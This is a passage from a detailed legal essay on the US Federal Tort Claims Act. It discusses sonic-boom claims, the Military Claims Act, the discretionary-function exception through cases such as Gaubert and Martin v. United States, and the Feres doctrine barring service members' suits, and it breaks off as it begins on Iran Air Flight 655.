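Rehnquist relied on the word "wrongful," so the majority did not decide whether the discretionary-function exception also protected the flight. Stewart argued that it did not. He understood the exception as a way to stop judges from second-guessing policy in tort suits. Under strict liability, a judge asks only whether the boom caused the damage and how much the damage was worth. The government would owe the same amount even if the decision to fly over Nashville at three times the speed of sound was entirely correct.

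Stewart was right about what the judge would have to decide. But his argument fits the text less well, since the exception bars "any claim" based on the exercise of a discretionary function, and a claim for boom damage is arguably based on the decision to fly. Damages could also influence that decision by making flights more expensive. Whether this is a drawback depends on whether officials should consider the cost of damage to houses when they choose a route.

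### Criticism and defense of the rule

Stewart relied on scholars who had attacked the *Dalehite* passage for years. Cornelius Peck, one of the government's lawyers in *Dalehite*, criticized it in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1957, and Jacoby published an article in the *Federal Bar Journal* in 1964. Stewart cited both for the view that the Court had implicitly dropped the rule, and he also cited Peck's account of the Act's history.

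Much of the criticism concerned fairness. Stewart thought it defied common sense to treat a federal road crew's blasting differently from a private builder's. He quoted the reasoning in *Rayonier* that spreading such losses would burden each taxpayer only slightly, while the whole loss might leave the injured person destitute. Morrison added that the federal government, with its armed forces, space flights and atomic energy program, engages in more abnormally dangerous activity than anyone else. Excluding those activities from the Act means victims must either go back to Congress for private bills or bear the loss themselves.

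Morrison recognized that the same fact could support the rule, since a government with so many dangerous programs might reasonably hesitate to insure everyone against all of them. He also reported that most commentators and the great majority of courts thought the Act, as written, excluded strict liability. They may well have been right about the text, even if the result is unfair. If so, Congress has to provide the remedy.

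Stone argued that Congress had already provided a remedy in the Military Claims Act. The Act does not require fault and pays only for harm that the FTCA does not cover, which suggests that Congress knew the FTCA left a gap. But it helps only people whom the armed services have harmed, not the neighbor of a Forest Service blasting site.

### What a plaintiff can still prove

Plaintiffs can still try to prove negligence. William Ward was working under a car near Pittsburgh in 1965 when it fell on him, and he blamed a sonic boom from an Air Force bomber. In *Ward v. United States* (1973), the Third Circuit held that *Nelms* ruled out strict liability and that the decision to fly over Pittsburgh was discretionary. But the pilots might still have flown carelessly, and the government's sworn statements came from two generals and a colonel who had not been in the plane. The court therefore sent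 the case back to let Ward look for evidence of negligence.

In the Fifth Circuit's *Abraham v. United States* (1972), Bernard Abraham's family alleged that a sonic boom over McComb, Mississippi, in 1968 had caused a mill to explode and burn, killing him. The pilot swore that he had followed his instructions on route, altitude and speed. The family's expert, an Air Force colonel, believed that someone had mismanaged the flight but did not describe the mistake, and this time the court dismissed the claim. In both cases, the government held almost all the evidence of what happened in the cockpit.

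Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself," a court can infer negligence from an accident that does not normally happen when people are careful. In *Goodwin v. United States* (1956), which the note *Aviation Law* describes, a Marine Corps plane dropped a practice bomb that sank a fishing boat. The owner won despite being unable to prove what had gone wrong. Another appeals court applied the doctrine but rejected strict liability in a case about a post office window that fell on a customer's hand.

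Parker thought that this inference and strict liability led to nearly the same result when a plane crashed. The results differ when the government can explain the accident. At the argument in *Nelms*, Justice White asked about a plane brought down by a planted bomb, and Stone replied that the government would not have to pay the people below. The inference also does not help a plaintiff when careful conduct regularly produces the harm, as with the sonic boom that every supersonic flight makes.

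A plaintiff can also show that an employee broke a safety rule. The Air Force regulation required supersonic flights over land to stay above 30,000 feet, and the Fifth Circuit indicated that the Abrahams might have gotten a trial if a witness had seen the plane below its prescribed minimum. Vaguer rules are less useful, such as the instruction to give civilians "maximum protection" "whenever feasible," which the government could argue left commanders free to choose. Even with a clear violation, the plaintiff still has to show that it caused the harm and that state law would make a private person liable.

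### The Military Claims Act

The Military Claims Act (U.S. Code section 2733, *Property loss; personal injury or death*, 2021) lets the armed services, the Coast Guard and the Defense Department pay for injury, death and property damage "incident to noncombat activities." The Air Force's rules (eCFR, *Military Claims Act*) define noncombat activities as particularly military activities that have little parallel in civilian life. A claimant has to prove only causation and damages. The Air Force may pay even if the harm came from a discretionary decision, although such a decision would defeat a claim under the FTCA.

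These terms are generous, but payment is discretionary because the Act provides that the services "may" pay. A claimant has two years to file and can appeal only to a higher authority within the service. U.S. Code section 2735 makes the settlement of a claim final and conclusive. The Air Force's rules exclude claims arising from combat activities, floods or service members' injuries incident to their service, and claims by people who live in foreign countries. They also let the Air Force refuse a claim that it considers contrary to public policy or to the best interests of the United States. Civilian agencies have no authority under the Act.

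Until 1958, a service could pay up to $1,000 on its own. Congress raised that limit in stages to $100,000 in 1984, where it remains. If an award is larger, the service pays the first $100,000 and sends the rest to the Treasury for payment. Before 1984, it had to report the excess to Congress.

Stone told the justices that the Air Force routinely paid for sonic boom damage, most often broken windows. But an Air Force engineer inspected Nelms's house and concluded that a boom could not have cracked the walls. The Air Force also decided that no boom had caused Ward's injury. Ward filed his lawsuit in 1967 and waited until 1971 for that decision, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania in *Ward v. United States* (1971).

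Sonic boom tests over Oklahoma City in 1964 produced far more claims, although the civilian Federal Aviation Agency made the initial decisions. DENIX's *Sonic Boom* (2024), a Defense Department bulletin, counts 4,629 damage claims and 15,116 formal complaints from six months of flights, at eight a day. Ortiz's popular account, *That time the Air Force bombarded Oklahoma City with sonic booms*, reports that the agency rejected 94 percent of the claims. One claimant was an officer, Major Robert Brown. The Carl Albert Center's *Unresolved Sonic Boom Damage Claim* (1964) records that the agency blamed normal wear and tear for the damage to his property. A senator asked for a review, and the Secretary of the Air Force also refused the claim.

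Some of these refusals were probably correct, since plaster cracks for many reasons and people listening for booms will notice old damage. But when fault does not matter, a claim depends almost entirely on causation, and the Act leaves that question to the service that flew the plane. Nelms had wanted a judge to decide it, but Allen told the Supreme Court that no court had ever held a trial on whether the boom damaged the house.

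## Which government decisions are protected as discretionary today?

The discretionary-function exception protects a federal employee's decision if the employee was free to choose what to do and the choice is of a kind that could rest on policy. The employee's rank does not matter, nor does whether anyone considered policy. The Supreme Court developed this test in cases decided between 1955 and 1991. Courts have applied the exception to reject claims over nuclear weapons tests and the flooding of New Orleans, and in October 2026 an appeals court held that it covers an FBI raid on the wrong house.

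### From *Indian Towing* to *Gaubert*

In *Dalehite*, Justice Reed noted that officials made the choices behind the Texas City shipment at a planning level. Many lower courts turned his remark into a rule that the exception protected planning but not operations. *Indian Towing* seemed to support this rule two years after *Dalehite*, because the Court held five to four that the Coast Guard could be liable for failing to keep the lighthouse lamp working. But the government had conceded that the exception did not apply, so the case settled little about the exception's scope.

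*United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) undermined the distinction. In 1973 a lavatory fire filled a Boeing 707 with smoke near Paris and killed more than 120 people. The airline and the victims' families claimed that federal inspectors had carelessly certified a plane whose waste bin did not meet fire-safety regulations. The aviation agency made manufacturers responsible for compliance and only spot-checked their work. Chief Justice Burger, writing for a unanimous Court, held that spot-checking was a policy choice about how to use a limited staff. The exception also covered the inspectors who decided which items to check, because it depends on the nature of the conduct rather than the status of the person.

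*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) gave plaintiffs their most useful argument, that the exception does not protect officials who fail to do what a statute, regulation or agency policy specifically prescribes. Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he swallowed a dose of oral polio vaccine, which gave him polio and left him almost completely paralyzed. His family alleged that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the regulations required, and that another had released a batch that failed the safety standards. The government argued that the exception covers everything officials do in a regulatory program. The Court, again unanimous, rejected that argument in an opinion by Justice Marshall. Officials have no discretion over a step they are required to take, so the family could sue if officials had skipped one.

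The last case in the series, *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), concerned a failing savings and loan association in Texas. Federal regulators had pressed it to replace its managers and then involved themselves in its daily business, down to salary disputes. Thomas Gaubert, its former chairman and largest shareholder, blamed them for $100 million in losses. The Fifth Circuit let him sue over their involvement in the daily business because that involvement was operational. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice White wrote that running a bank day to day regularly requires choosing among permissible courses, and that those choices can serve a policy such as protecting the federal deposit insurance fund. Reed's phrase about planning had only described the decisions in *Dalehite* and did not mean that operational decisions could never be discretionary.

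White also made the second step easier for the government to satisfy. Courts ask only whether the employee's actions are "susceptible to policy analysis," regardless of what the employee had in mind. If the rules leave the employee a choice, courts presume that the employee based it on policy, and the plaintiff has to show that it was not the kind of choice that can be based on policy. White's example of an unprotected act was careless driving on official business. A driver constantly makes choices, but they have nothing to do with the program's policy.

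Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought an official's rank should still matter. In an example that recalls Texas City, he argued that a dock foreman's decision to pack bags of fertilizer too tightly should not be protected, even if the foreman carefully weighed cost against safety, because weighing them is not his job. He thought the same decision by the Secretary of Agriculture should be protected. No other justice joined his opinion.

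### Working through the two steps

Suppose a Forest Service foreman uses twenty pounds of explosive to blast rock for a road, and the shock cracks the foundation of a house within 300 feet. The agency's blasting manual prohibits using more than ten pounds that close to a house. At the first step, a court would find that the foreman was not free to choose that amount, so the exception does not apply and the court does not reach the second step. The homeowner still has to prove negligence under state law, and the foreman's violation of the manual is good evidence of it.

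Now suppose the manual tells crews only to choose charges suited to the site, with due regard for safety, cost and schedule. The foreman uses the same twenty pounds because he wants to finish before it snows. He had a choice, so the court moves to the second step. A policymaker might weigh speed against the risk to nearby houses, and the manual tells crews to consider both. The court will presume that the foreman was carrying out the agency's policy, and the neighbor will probably lose.

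The result is less predictable if the foreman meant to use ten pounds and miscounted, because it depends largely on how broadly the judge describes the decision. The foreman had no policy reason for the mistake, just as a driver has none for being careless. In *Coulthurst v. United States* (2000), a prisoner was hurt when a cable snapped on a weight machine. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and nearby states, held that the exception would not protect an inspector who had been lazy or inattentive. A court that looks at the task as a whole might instead say that deciding how carefully to check charges is a choice about how to use staff time, as spot-checking was in *Varig*.

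The exception still protects employees who follow official directions, as it did in *Dalehite*, so a binding rule helps a victim only when an employee breaks it. The neighbor would therefore lose again if the manual had required twenty pounds.

### Nuclear weapons tests

The government exploded nuclear weapons above ground in Nevada in the 1950s and early 1960s, and fallout drifted over towns downwind. Nearly 1,200 people sued in *Allen v. United States*, blaming the fallout for cancers and deaths. Judge Bruce Jenkins of the federal district court in Utah tried 24 sample claims. In 1984 he found the government liable in ten of them and awarded more than $2.6 million. He accepted that he could not review the decision to test, but he held that the people who ran the tests had carelessly failed to measure the fallout properly and to tell residents how to reduce their exposure.

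The Tenth Circuit reversed in 1987. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge, had left its test managers to decide how to protect the public, and the residents could not identify a specific required procedure that the managers had ignored. One judge agreed reluctantly, saying many people would be surprised that the principle that the king can do no wrong still applied two centuries after the country rejected George III. Congress later set up a program to pay many of the people exposed.

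People who had taken part in the tests lost in a separate case two months later. Anderson (1987), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *In re Consolidated United States Atmospheric Testing Litigation*, adopted most of the trial judge's opinion. The plaintiffs conceded that the decision to hold the tests was discretionary, but argued that the scientists who planned for the radiation had used scientific judgment, not policy judgment. They also argued that the government should be liable for failing to enforce its own safety requirements.

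The second argument anticipated *Berkovitz*, but the wording of the safety plans defeated it. The plans limited exposure but let the officer in charge of a test allow more if the situation required, and they described strict adherence to the standards for routine work as "not realistic." Anderson reasoned that, under the plans, officers were meant to weigh protection against the aims of the test, so safety decisions, including those made by scientists, were part of the policy decisions. He added that a trial would require a court to reexamine how the tests were run, which would hamper future weapons tests.

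Safety conflicted with the aims of some tests. The military wanted to expose troops to battlefield conditions, and its commanders disagreed with the Atomic Energy Commission over where the troops should be. A judge has no obvious standard for settling that dispute. Some of the other failures the plaintiffs alleged, such as not following the plan's own guidelines on protective clothing and decontamination, look less like policy judgments. The plans also allowed officers to exceed the exposure limits only in special circumstances. After *Berkovitz*, a participant who could prove overexposure during routine work might have gotten past the first step. The court had other grounds for dismissing many of these claims, however, including the bar on suits by service members.

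The Ninth Circuit later became less willing to treat safety decisions as policy decisions. In *Whisnant v. United States* (2005), a man said that mold in a naval base's grocery store had made him ill. The court held that the Navy had discretion over how to design its safety inspections, but not over whether to carry them out with care. It also said that professional judgments about safety rarely involve policy. The test participants had lost with a similar argument, which shows how much the outcome can depend on which court hears a case and when.

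### The flooding of New Orleans

Floodwalls and levees built by the Army Corps of Engineers failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and most of New Orleans flooded. Residents sued over the walls along the city's drainage canals, but the Flood Control Act of 1928, which is separate from the FTCA, provides that the United States bears "no liability of any kind" for damage from floods or flood waters. Judge Stanwood Duval sharply criticized the Corps in 2008 but held that the 1928 law required him to dismiss these claims. This immunity does not depend on discretion, so it applies even if the Corps broke a binding rule.

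Other residents blamed a shipping channel, the Mississippi River-Gulf Outlet. Ships' wakes had worn away its unprotected banks until it was about three times as wide as designed. The wider channel let larger waves build and strike the levee beside it. Duval held that the 1928 immunity did not apply because the Corps had dug the channel for navigation. In 2009 he found that the Corps had known of the erosion for decades and had negligently failed to armor the banks with rock. He awarded about $720,000 to four people and a business, while many thousands of similar claims were pending.

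Three judges of the Fifth Circuit upheld the awards in March 2012. They reasoned that the Corps had made a scientific mistake, not a policy choice, when it misjudged whether erosion endangered the levee. In September the same judges withdrew that opinion and ruled for the government. They still thought the 1928 immunity did not cover the channel. But they now held that the Corps had considered alternatives to armoring, such as dredging and raising the levee, and that its delay was open to policy analysis even though its actual reasons were sometimes unknown.

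The second ruling follows *Gaubert* more closely, because the actual reasons for a decision are irrelevant under *Gaubert*. It also shows how little a trial judge's findings may help victims at the second step. Almost any failure to fix a known danger saves money or time, so a lawyer can usually describe it afterward as a decision about priorities. Property owners also brought takings claims, which do not depend on the FTCA.

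### *Martin v. United States*

Before dawn on October 18, 2017, an FBI team looking for a gang member broke down the door of Trina Martin's house in Atlanta. The agents set off a flashbang grenade, handcuffed her partner, Toi Cliatt, and held the family at gunpoint before realizing they had the wrong house. Martin's seven-year-old son was in another room. The team leader, Lawrence Guerra, blamed a GPS device, which he had thrown away. According to the Institute for Justice, the public-interest law firm representing the family, the house number was posted on the mailbox and nobody checked it.

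The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Georgia and two neighboring states, ruled against the family in 2024. As the Congressional Research Service explains, it dismissed the negligence claims because agents had discretion over how to prepare for the raid. It held that the exception did not bar the claims for assault and other deliberate wrongs, because it read the law-enforcement amendment of the 1970s to override every exception in the Act. It then rejected those claims under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law. It reasoned that the United States was not liable under state law if an officer's acts furthered federal policy and complied with federal law.

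The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Supremacy Clause defense in June 2025. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that the FTCA is a federal law that adopts state tort law as its standard, so the two usually don't conflict. Congress also had not included this defense among those it gave the government. The ruling affects much more than police raids, because almost any federal program furthers some federal policy. But the Court also limited the law-enforcement amendment to the intentional-tort exception, where Congress had placed it, so the family's assault claims were no longer automatically exempt from the discretionary-function exception.

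The justices did not decide whether that exception covers a raid on the wrong house. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2025) had limited the case to the Supremacy Clause and the scope of the amendment. SCOTUSblog quotes Gorsuch as acknowledging that "important questions" remained about whether the exception can ever bar a suit like this one. He also noted that lower-court judges report struggling with *Gaubert*. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wrote separately that a choice qualifies only if it involves the kind of policy judgment the exception was designed to protect. She doubted that the agents' choices did.

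The case went back to the Eleventh Circuit, which ruled on October 7, 2026. The three judges held that the exception shields the United States but that the family can seek to hold Guerra personally liable, according to ABC News' *Appeals court says family cannot take the government to trial* (2026). A jury could find that he violated the family's constitutional rights by not making reasonable efforts to avoid the mistake.

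The agent's discretion was protected even though he may have violated the Constitution, partly because of where the case was heard. *Adjusting Immunity for Unconstitutional Torts* counts eight federal appeals courts that refuse to apply the discretionary function exception to unconstitutional conduct. The courts that do apply it are chiefly the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits. In most of the country, the finding against Guerra would have helped the family's claim against the government too.

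The judges were unhappy with their own result. Manins (2026), in *Atlanta family's landmark case against FBI revived by federal judges*, reports that they called the circuit's precedents "a mess" and thought these conflicted with Congress's apparent intent. A three-judge panel cannot overrule those precedents, so the judges urged the full court to reconsider them. As of November 25, 2026, the full court was considering whether to do so, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, a progressive legal organization.

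### Should the exception be this broad?

The main argument for the exception is separation of powers. Elected officials and their appointees answer to voters for decisions about how much risk to accept and how much to spend on reducing it. If a judge could award damages whenever such a decision looked unreasonable in hindsight, the judge would in effect be making it. In *Varig*, Burger wrote that the exception was meant to prevent this kind of second-guessing through tort suits.

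Another argument, which Contino and Kuersten describe, is that if the government could be held liable, officials would choose whatever carried the least legal risk, even when another choice was better for the public. Officials might also stop writing down the risks they had considered, for fear that a plaintiff's lawyer would use those records in court. *Gaubert* offers some protection against this, because a court that ignores actual motives has less reason to question officials about their private deliberations.

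But because courts ignore motives, the exception also protects actions that nobody chose. The Institute for Justice points out that none of the agents weighed the alternatives and decided to raid Martin's house; they raided it by mistake. Letting the family recover damages would not have required a judge to review any FBI policy, unless the lack of a procedure for checking addresses counts as a policy.

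The lack of a procedure leads to the most troubling complaint about the test, that it rewards agencies for not writing binding safety rules. A rule requiring agents to read the house number before breaking down a door would probably have saved the Martins' claim at the first step. According to the American Constitution Society (2025), a liberal legal group, *Martin* left open whether the exception bars suits over conduct that federal law or policy does not directly prescribe. If it does, an agency exposes itself to suits when it turns its best practices into firm rules, but stays protected if it tells its staff to use good judgment. The nuclear test plans let officers set aside the exposure limits, which helped shield the government from suits whether or not the plans were written for that purpose.

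How strongly agencies respond to this incentive is uncertain. They have good reasons to write firm rules anyway, because rules make inexperienced staff safer and let managers discipline people who ignore them. The Judgment Fund also pays most FTCA awards, so a lost case rarely costs an agency much of its own budget. That weakens the complaint, but it weakens the defense of the exception just as much, because the prospect of paying damages will not make officials timid if their agencies hardly notice the loss.

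*Disarming the Discretionary Function Exception* (Harvey, 2026) proposes a narrower test for law enforcement. The government would have to prove that the exception applies, and the exception would not cover operational officials who have no authority to make policy. This resembles Scalia's view in *Gaubert*, and it would have let the Martins sue. It would work less well for programs such as weapons tests, where someone on site may have only minutes to decide whether a change in the wind justifies a delay. For those programs, Congress could remove the choice by writing specific safety steps into the statute. Under *Berkovitz*, the exception would not protect an employee who skipped a required step, but victims would still have no claim if employees took every step and the harm happened anyway.

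## Can service members sue when a military program injures them?

Service members usually cannot sue the United States for injuries incident to their service, even when an official caused the injury by breaking a binding safety rule. The Supreme Court created this bar in 1950, although the text of the FTCA does not contain it. Courts have since applied it to atomic tests, secret drug experiments and ordinary traffic accidents. Injured service members can get veterans' benefits without proving fault, but these are often worth much less than damages would be.

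### The three cases behind the rule

In *Brooks v. United States* (1949), an Army truck hit a car carrying two brothers, both soldiers on furlough, killing one and injuring the other. The Supreme Court let the survivor and his brother's estate sue. Because Congress had written exceptions for combat and for claims arising abroad, the Court thought it "absurd" to believe that Congress had forgotten about service members. But it added that an injury incident to military service would be "a wholly different case."

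The next year, the Court decided three such cases together in *Feres v. United States* (1950). A soldier named Feres died in a barracks fire at Pine Camp, New York, allegedly because the Army had housed him in a building with a defective heating plant and had not kept an adequate fire watch. Another soldier, Jefferson, had abdominal surgery while in the Army. About eight months later, after his discharge, a surgeon removed a 30-inch-long towel marked "Medical Department U. S. Army" from his stomach. The third soldier, Griggs, died after allegedly careless treatment by Army surgeons.

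The Court ruled unanimously against all three. Justice Jackson, who dissented in *Dalehite* three years later, wrote that the government is not liable when a service member's injury results from or happens during "activity incident to service." Lawyers call this rule the Feres doctrine.

Jackson admitted that much of the evidence supported letting service members sue. The Act covers negligence by members of the armed forces acting in the line of duty. It exempts claims arising from combatant activities "during time of war," which implies that other military claims can go ahead. All but two of the eighteen tort claims bills introduced in Congress between 1925 and 1935 expressly excluded service members, but the bill that became law did not. Jackson conceded that no reading could be "above challenge" and noted that Congress could correct the Court if it was wrong.

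### Do the reasons hold up?

Jackson first relied on the private-person test. No private person can raise an army, and he knew of no American law that had let a soldier recover for negligence from his officers or his government. A civilian surgeon who left a towel in a patient would be liable, but Jackson thought "like circumstances" had to include the patient's military status. The Court gave up this reasoning in *Indian Towing*, when it allowed a suit over a lighthouse that no private person would run. In *United States v. Brown* (1954), it had already let a discharged veteran sue over treatment at a government hospital, so the government can evidently be compared to a private hospital.

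He also thought it irrational for a soldier's rights to depend on state law, since soldiers cannot choose where they serve. Justice Scalia later called this an "absurd justification," because recovering in some states is better than recovering in none. Federal prisoners do not choose where they live either, and the Court has let them sue under the FTCA since 1963.

Jackson's better argument was that Congress had already set up a benefits system that paid injured service members without litigation. Griggs's widow stood to receive more than $22,000 from it, while Illinois law capped damages for a death at $15,000. Jackson reasoned that if Congress had expected soldiers to collect both benefits and damages, it would have said how to combine them. The system also pays for accidents that nobody could have prevented, which the FTCA never does. In that respect a soldier is better off than a homeowner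 like Nelms, who could not recover for sonic boom damage without proving fault.

However, the Court has never treated benefits as a substitute for damages in other cases. The surviving Brooks brother could sue even though he had received benefits, and the Court suggested that a judge could subtract them from the award. Congress also expressly made the compensation program for civilian federal employees their exclusive remedy, but it did not do so in the program for veterans.

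Courts now most often cite military discipline as the reason to bar these suits, but that reason does not appear in *Feres*. The Court introduced it in *Brown*, and by 1985 it had described the arguments about state law and benefits as "no longer controlling." It revived both arguments in *United States v. Johnson* (1987). A Coast Guard helicopter on a rescue mission in Hawaii had flown into a mountain after civilian air traffic controllers took over its radar guidance, and the pilot's widow sued, blaming the controllers. Justice Powell, writing for five justices, held that her suit could still harm discipline, because soldiers who sue their government may lose the loyalty that effective service requires.

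Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, replied that if the helicopter had crashed into a house, the homeowner could have sued, and the trial would have examined the same military decisions. In *Carter v. United States* (2025), Thomas argued more generally that the Feres doctrine turns on who was injured, even though whether a court has to second-guess an order depends on who gave it. Congress had also dealt with sensitive military decisions through the exceptions for combat, foreign countries and discretionary functions.

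Figley (2019), a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, defended *Feres* before a House subcommittee as a good-faith reading of what Congress intended. Jackson's good faith is easy to accept, since he set out the opposing evidence himself. But the statute's text favors the critics, because his reading makes the combatant-activities exception nearly redundant in suits by service members, since nearly everyone injured in combat is injured incident to service.

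### Atomic tests

According to a 2006 appeals court opinion by Judge Griffith, atomic tests allegedly exposed about 195,000 members of the armed forces to dangerous radiation. Service in occupied Hiroshima and Nagasaki allegedly exposed another 220,000.

In 1953, Stanley Jaffee's commanders at Camp Desert Rock, Nevada, ordered him and other soldiers to stand in a field while a nuclear device exploded a short distance away. He alleged that officials knew of the danger and gave the soldiers no protection. The Third Circuit held that neither Jaffee nor his wife had a claim under the Federal Tort Claims Act, a ruling it later described in *Hinkie v. United States* (1983).

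*In Re Consolidated US Atmospheric Testing Lit* (Schwarzer, 1985) involved 43 consolidated suits, and most of the plaintiffs were in the military when the alleged exposure occurred. Proving that officials broke a mandatory safety rule would not have helped those service members, because the Feres doctrine applies whether or not officials had discretion.

The rule can also bar suits by relatives who never served. The Daily Journal's *Are the kids okay* describes a man named Monaco, whose radiation exposure in the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb program, caused colon cancer. He learned in 1971 that the radiation had also caused a genetic change that led to his daughter being born with a brain defect. Courts dismissed both their suits, and the appeals court affirmed, although it said the doctrine stood on "shaky ground."

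### The LSD experiments

In February 1958 James Stanley, an Army master sergeant, volunteered to test clothing designed to protect against chemical weapons. Researchers at an Army laboratory in Maryland secretly gave him LSD four times that month, as Scalia recounted in *United States et al. v. Stanley* (1987). Stanley said he suffered hallucinations and memory loss, and that he sometimes woke at night and beat his wife and children without remembering it. He left the Army in 1969, and his marriage ended a year later. The Army first told him about the LSD in December 1975, in a letter asking him to take part in a follow-up study.

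Stanley sued under the FTCA and lost because he had been on active duty in an Army program. He then argued that the Army had wronged him again after his discharge by failing to warn or treat him. The trial court held that the alleged failure was not separate from the original wrong.

Stanley also sued the responsible officials for violating the Constitution, a kind of suit that the Westfall Act later left open to civilians. The Supreme Court rejected his claim five to four. Scalia wrote the opinion about a month after arguing in *Johnson* that *Feres* was wrong. The two positions are compatible because *Johnson* involved a statute that authorized suits against the government, whereas no statute authorized Stanley's suit against the officials, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces.

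Scalia's opinion contains perhaps the best practical defense of the "incident to service" test. If a narrower rule barred only suits that threatened discipline, a judge would have to investigate whether a given suit did. Officers might have to testify about their commands before the court knew whether the suit could proceed.

Justice Brennan, dissenting, wrote that Stanley was allegedly one of 1,000 soldiers whom Army Intelligence had secretly given LSD. He quoted a 1959 Army study, which observed that claimants would have to prove the drug caused their injury and that proper security could keep its use secret. Service members can still ask a court to order the military to stop unlawful conduct. But as Brennan pointed out, such an order comes too late for people already injured, and soldiers cannot ask a court to stop an experiment they do not know about.

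Congress eventually compensated Stanley by passing a law specifically for him, as it had for victims before 1946. *An Act For the relief of James B. Stanley*, passed in 1994, paid him $400,577. In return, he gave up all his claims and any further veterans' or Defense Department benefits for the injury.

### When the manufacturer pays

A service member can still sue a private company, as the soldier in *Hencely v. Fluor* did. But the Supreme Court held in *Stencel Aero Engineering Corp. v. United States* (1977) that if the company has to pay for a mistake that was partly the government's, it cannot make the government pay it back.

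In June 1973 the ejection system of an F-100 fighter malfunctioned during a midair emergency and permanently injured Captain John Donham of the Missouri Air National Guard. He received a pension of about $1,500 a month and sued for $2.5 million. Stencel, which had made the system, blamed faulty government specifications and components and asked the court to make the United States cover whatever Stencel had to pay Donham.

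Chief Justice Burger, writing for seven justices, rejected Stencel's claim. He reasoned that the trial would examine the same military decisions whether Donham or Stencel sued. He also thought the claim would evade the limit that veterans' benefits set on what the government owed for Donham's injury. Quoting Rehnquist's opinion in *Nelms*, he wrote that allowing the claim would admit "at the back door" what Congress had turned away at the front.

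Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, found this hard to reconcile with how courts treated civilian federal employees. Lower courts had let manufacturers recover from the government when those employees were hurt, even though the employees' compensation statute, unlike the veterans' statute, expressly makes benefits the government's only liability.

Burger also observed that courts had been rejecting claims like Stencel's since 1964, so the company could have accounted for the risk when it negotiated its contract. This argument is fair when a company can estimate the risk, although taxpayers may then cover part of the cost anyway through higher prices. It is weaker for a new technology whose dangers only the government, or nobody, knows.

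Veterans who blamed their illnesses on Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, could not recover from the government, so they sued the manufacturers, which settled. Some manufacturers then tried to recover the cost from the government under their contracts, arguing that it had agreed to indemnify them or had guaranteed its specifications. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in 1996, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Hercules, Inc. v. United States*.

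### *Carter* and *Beck*

The Supreme Court has not decided a case on the scope of *Feres* since 1987, and it declined two opportunities to do so in 2025. Ryan Carter was an inactive-duty reservist in the Air National Guard who also worked for it as a civilian technician. In 2018, elective neck surgery at a military hospital left him paralyzed in all four limbs. The Fourth Circuit held that *Feres* barred his suit, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in February 2025.

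Thomas dissented, pointing out that a veteran injured by the same staff in the same hospital could have sued. He also noted that the appeals courts have split on suits over sexual assault by another soldier, toxic chemicals in homes on bases, and harm to a servicewoman's child from careless prenatal care. He advised lower courts to stop looking for a principle in the Supreme Court's decisions and to let a suit proceed unless a binding decision had barred one on essentially the same facts.

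The second case arose from a traffic accident on April 15, 2021. Air Force Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck was riding his motorcycle home for lunch on a Missouri base when a civilian employee, distracted by her phone, turned a government van in front of him. He died at the scene. The driver pleaded guilty to a driving offense and later said the accident was entirely her fault. Beck's widow sued and lost in the lower courts.

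In *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, government lawyers Sauer, Shumate and Sturgill urged the justices not to take the case. They argued that Beck was on active duty, that his commander could recall him at any moment, and that the public had no access to the intersection. The Brooks brothers, by contrast, had been on furlough on a public highway. The lawyers also argued that a trial might require a court to examine how the military keeps its bases safe, and that the prospect of such suits could force the services to shift resources. That last argument is too broad, because a civilian visitor hit by the same van could sue and raise the same questions.

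The Court declined to hear the case in November 2025, although Justice Gorsuch voted to take it. Sotomayor (2025), in *Beck v. United States*, agreed with Thomas that *Feres* is hard to justify and produces "deeply unfair results." She still voted against review because the Court is especially reluctant to overturn its reading of a statute, which Congress can change. Congress had repeatedly considered bills to limit *Feres* without enacting them.

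Her argument is stronger than the usual argument from congressional silence, because Congress had plainly noticed the doctrine and chosen to leave it in the FTCA. In 2019 the House voted to let service members sue over some military malpractice. The Senate's bill had no such provision, and the two chambers compromised on a claims process run by the military. But Thomas answered that the Becks could win without overruling anything, since *Feres* itself had distinguished soldiers who were under no orders and on no military mission. He seems to be right on that narrower question, because a man going home for lunch is hard to distinguish from a man on furlough, unless being subject to recall makes the difference.

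### Benefits and malpractice claims

Beck's wife and son received $523,000 in benefits, along with monthly payments and free care at military medical facilities. In another case Thomas cited, a service member's family received $500,000 when it could reasonably have expected a wrongful-death award of $2 million to $3 million. Benefits are certain, though, while a family that sues has to prove negligence and may wait years and get nothing.

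The 2019 compromise added a malpractice provision, section 2733a of Title 10, to the Military Claims Act. The provision lets the Defense Department pay service members for some injuries and deaths caused by military health care. *Policymaking from the bench has harmed servicemembers for more than 75 years* (Scacchi and Levine, 2026) reports that the services received nearly 600 malpractice claims from 2020 to 2024 and approved 3 percent of them, or fewer than 20. Scacchi and Levine write for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm that wants the Court to overturn *Feres*. Their figures do not show how many rejected claims had merit. As with the sonic boom claims, however, the military judges complaints about its own conduct.

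This process covers only medical malpractice, so it would not have helped Beck's family or the soldiers at Camp Desert Rock. Congress can lift the bar for a particular group, as it did in the Camp Lejeune Justice Act for people exposed to contaminated water at a Marine base. Anyone else injured by a military program in the course of service has to rely on benefits, a suit against a private company, or a private bill like Stanley's.

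## What recourse did the families of Iran Air Flight 655 have?

On July 3, 1988, an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives of some of the dead sued in the United States and lost, because the shootdown fell under the FTCA's combatant-activities exception. The Iranian victims' families eventually received $61.8 million through a settlement between the two governments, in which the United States admitted no legal duty to pay.

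### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

During their war in the 1980s, Iran and Iraq attacked ships carrying each other's oil. In 1987 the US Navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers through the Gulf and was soon fighting Iranian forces. After a mine badly damaged an American frigate in April 1988, US warships destroyed three Iranian oil platforms and sank or damaged six naval vessels.

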